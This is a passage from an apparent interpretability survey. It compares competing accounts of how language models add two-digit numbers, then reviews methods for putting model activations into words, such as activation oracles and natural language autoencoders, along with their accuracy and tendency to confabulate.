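The schoolbook account and the two traced paths conflict most clearly, because both describe how the same model gets the same answer. The helix and the rules of thumb also both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but they can mostly be combined. The helix describes the format in which a layer stores numbers, and the rules describe what individual neurons do with those numbers. For example, a neuron that reads the circle with period 10 could follow the rule "active when the sum ends in 5". The same circle could supply the last-digit path in Claude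 3.5 Haiku, while the line and the circle with period 100 could supply the rough size.

The fit isn't perfect, since a few waves can't easily describe the features Anthropic researchers found for sums that begin with particular digits. The two papers also reach opposite conclusions about whether models have an algorithm for addition. Nikankin and colleagues say models have only a collection of rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say models use the clock. The answer depends partly on the missing step, which is how the model turns the helices for 36 and 59 into the helix for 95. If thousands of neurons with narrow rules do this together, the clock is a fair summary of what the layers do, and the rules describe how the neurons do it.

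The four accounts also predict different mistakes:

| Account | Likely wrong answers to 36 + 59 | When mistakes should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying | 85, from forgetting the 1 | When the last digits add up to 10 or more |
| Two paths | 85 or 105 if the rough size is wrong, 94 or 96 if the last digit is wrong | When either path is inaccurate |
| Rules of thumb | Numbers that fit many of the same rules, such as 85 | When the neurons give the right answer too little support |
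| Helix | 85 or 105 | When numbers at the same place on the circle with period 10 get similar scores |

GPT-J got 19.5% of the sums wrong. When its wrong answer was a number, it was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers 10 too low were not significantly more common in sums that need a carry, such as 36 + 59, which is evidence against the model simply failing to carry. They attribute the errors to the last stage, where the model's scores for possible answers rise and fall every 10 numbers, so when the correct answer is 95, 85 and 105 also score highly. A general preference for smaller numbers would explain why answers that are 10 too low are more common than answers that are 10 too high.

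These errors are evidence against carrying in GPT-J, but they don't show whether the helix or the two-path account is better. In the two-path account, if the rough estimate for 36 + 59 were 88 instead of 92, the answer would be 85, the nearest number ending in 5. The helix account predicts the same error.

The schoolbook method is therefore a serious problem for anyone who judges explanations by whether they are clear and give correct answers. It names sensible concepts, relates them correctly and always gives the right result, but its second step does not match the computation that Lindsey and colleagues traced. Evidence of carrying inside a model can also mislead, as the apparent carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B showed.

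An account can still be right without describing neurons. "Near 92" and "ends in 5" are concepts too, and they predict what happens when someone changes the model. The schoolbook account fails because its steps are wrong, not because it is too abstract.

### Systems that put activations into words

Asking Claude 3.5 Haiku about its method produced an explanation from its general knowledge of arithmetic. Researchers have since trained other models to describe activations directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, turned a copy of a language model into an "oracle" that receives activation vectors along with a question about them, such as whether the text was positive. The question contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the oracle's own activation h becomes

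h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

Here v is the vector from the model under study, rescaled to the same length as h. The team trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

The team measured accuracy on models whose secrets it already knew. In one test, a model had learned to hint at a word, such as "moon", but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, models had learned facts about fictional people, and the oracle saw activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Its accuracy was about 14% for the open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The oracles can therefore extract information that isn't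 in the prompt, but they are often wrong, and their answers don't indicate which ones are guesses.

Secrets make a better test than ordinary questions, which an oracle might answer by reconstructing the original text from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) shows that activations often contain enough information to do this, and that the describing model often answered from its own knowledge instead of the target's activations. Suppose we gave an oracle the activations for 36 + 59 and asked how the model was adding. It could recover the two numbers and describe carrying from its own knowledge of how schools teach addition, even if the activations contained no trace of a carry. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) traces part of the problem to training on questions, which mixes reading the activations with answering from general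 knowledge.

Confidence scores can help with some of these mistakes. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating how likely an oracle is to be right. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless. Checking how often 20 sampled answers agreed worked well, and scoring each possible answer worked better when someone could list the possibilities beforehand. But if an oracle described carrying all 20 times because it had learned the schoolbook method, checking for agreement wouldn't reveal the mistake. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) improves the training conversations and uses activations from several layers, though it says the largest gains will probably come from a better training task.

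Natural language autoencoders don't need questions at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation h in words and another to turn the description back into an activation ĥ. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

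In this formula, h̄ is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. The team also tested descriptions by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The team changed this to a mouse, converted both versions of the description into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

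A description can help with reconstruction and still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their systems often got the theme right but invented details, such as naming a particular king when the text mentioned only a dynasty. Lek, Xia and colleagues tested four of the released systems in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026). Given only the descriptions, another model picked the correct continuation of the text from ten options at least 96.6% of the time. Yet the original text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the descriptions' claims. When Lek and colleagues trained their own systems, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

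That figure probably overstates how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. For example, a plan to write "rabbit" may be in the activations before anything in the text supports it. Claims that contradict the text are harder to defend. One description gave several invented names as a singer's real name, although the text stated the correct one.

Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, learning that it points east or west rules out half the possibilities. But the average of east and west is zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before. Lek and colleagues instead gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trained it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, learning "east or west" identifies the direction as east. Across three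 models, this change kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

The new training still rewards descriptions for predicting activations, whether or not they are true. For 36 + 59, "carried the 1" might help the reconstructor because those words often appear near sums of this kind. The editing test would be more informative. If a description said the sum was near 92 and ended in 5, a researcher could change "near 92" to "near 72" and check whether the model's answer changed from 95 to 75.
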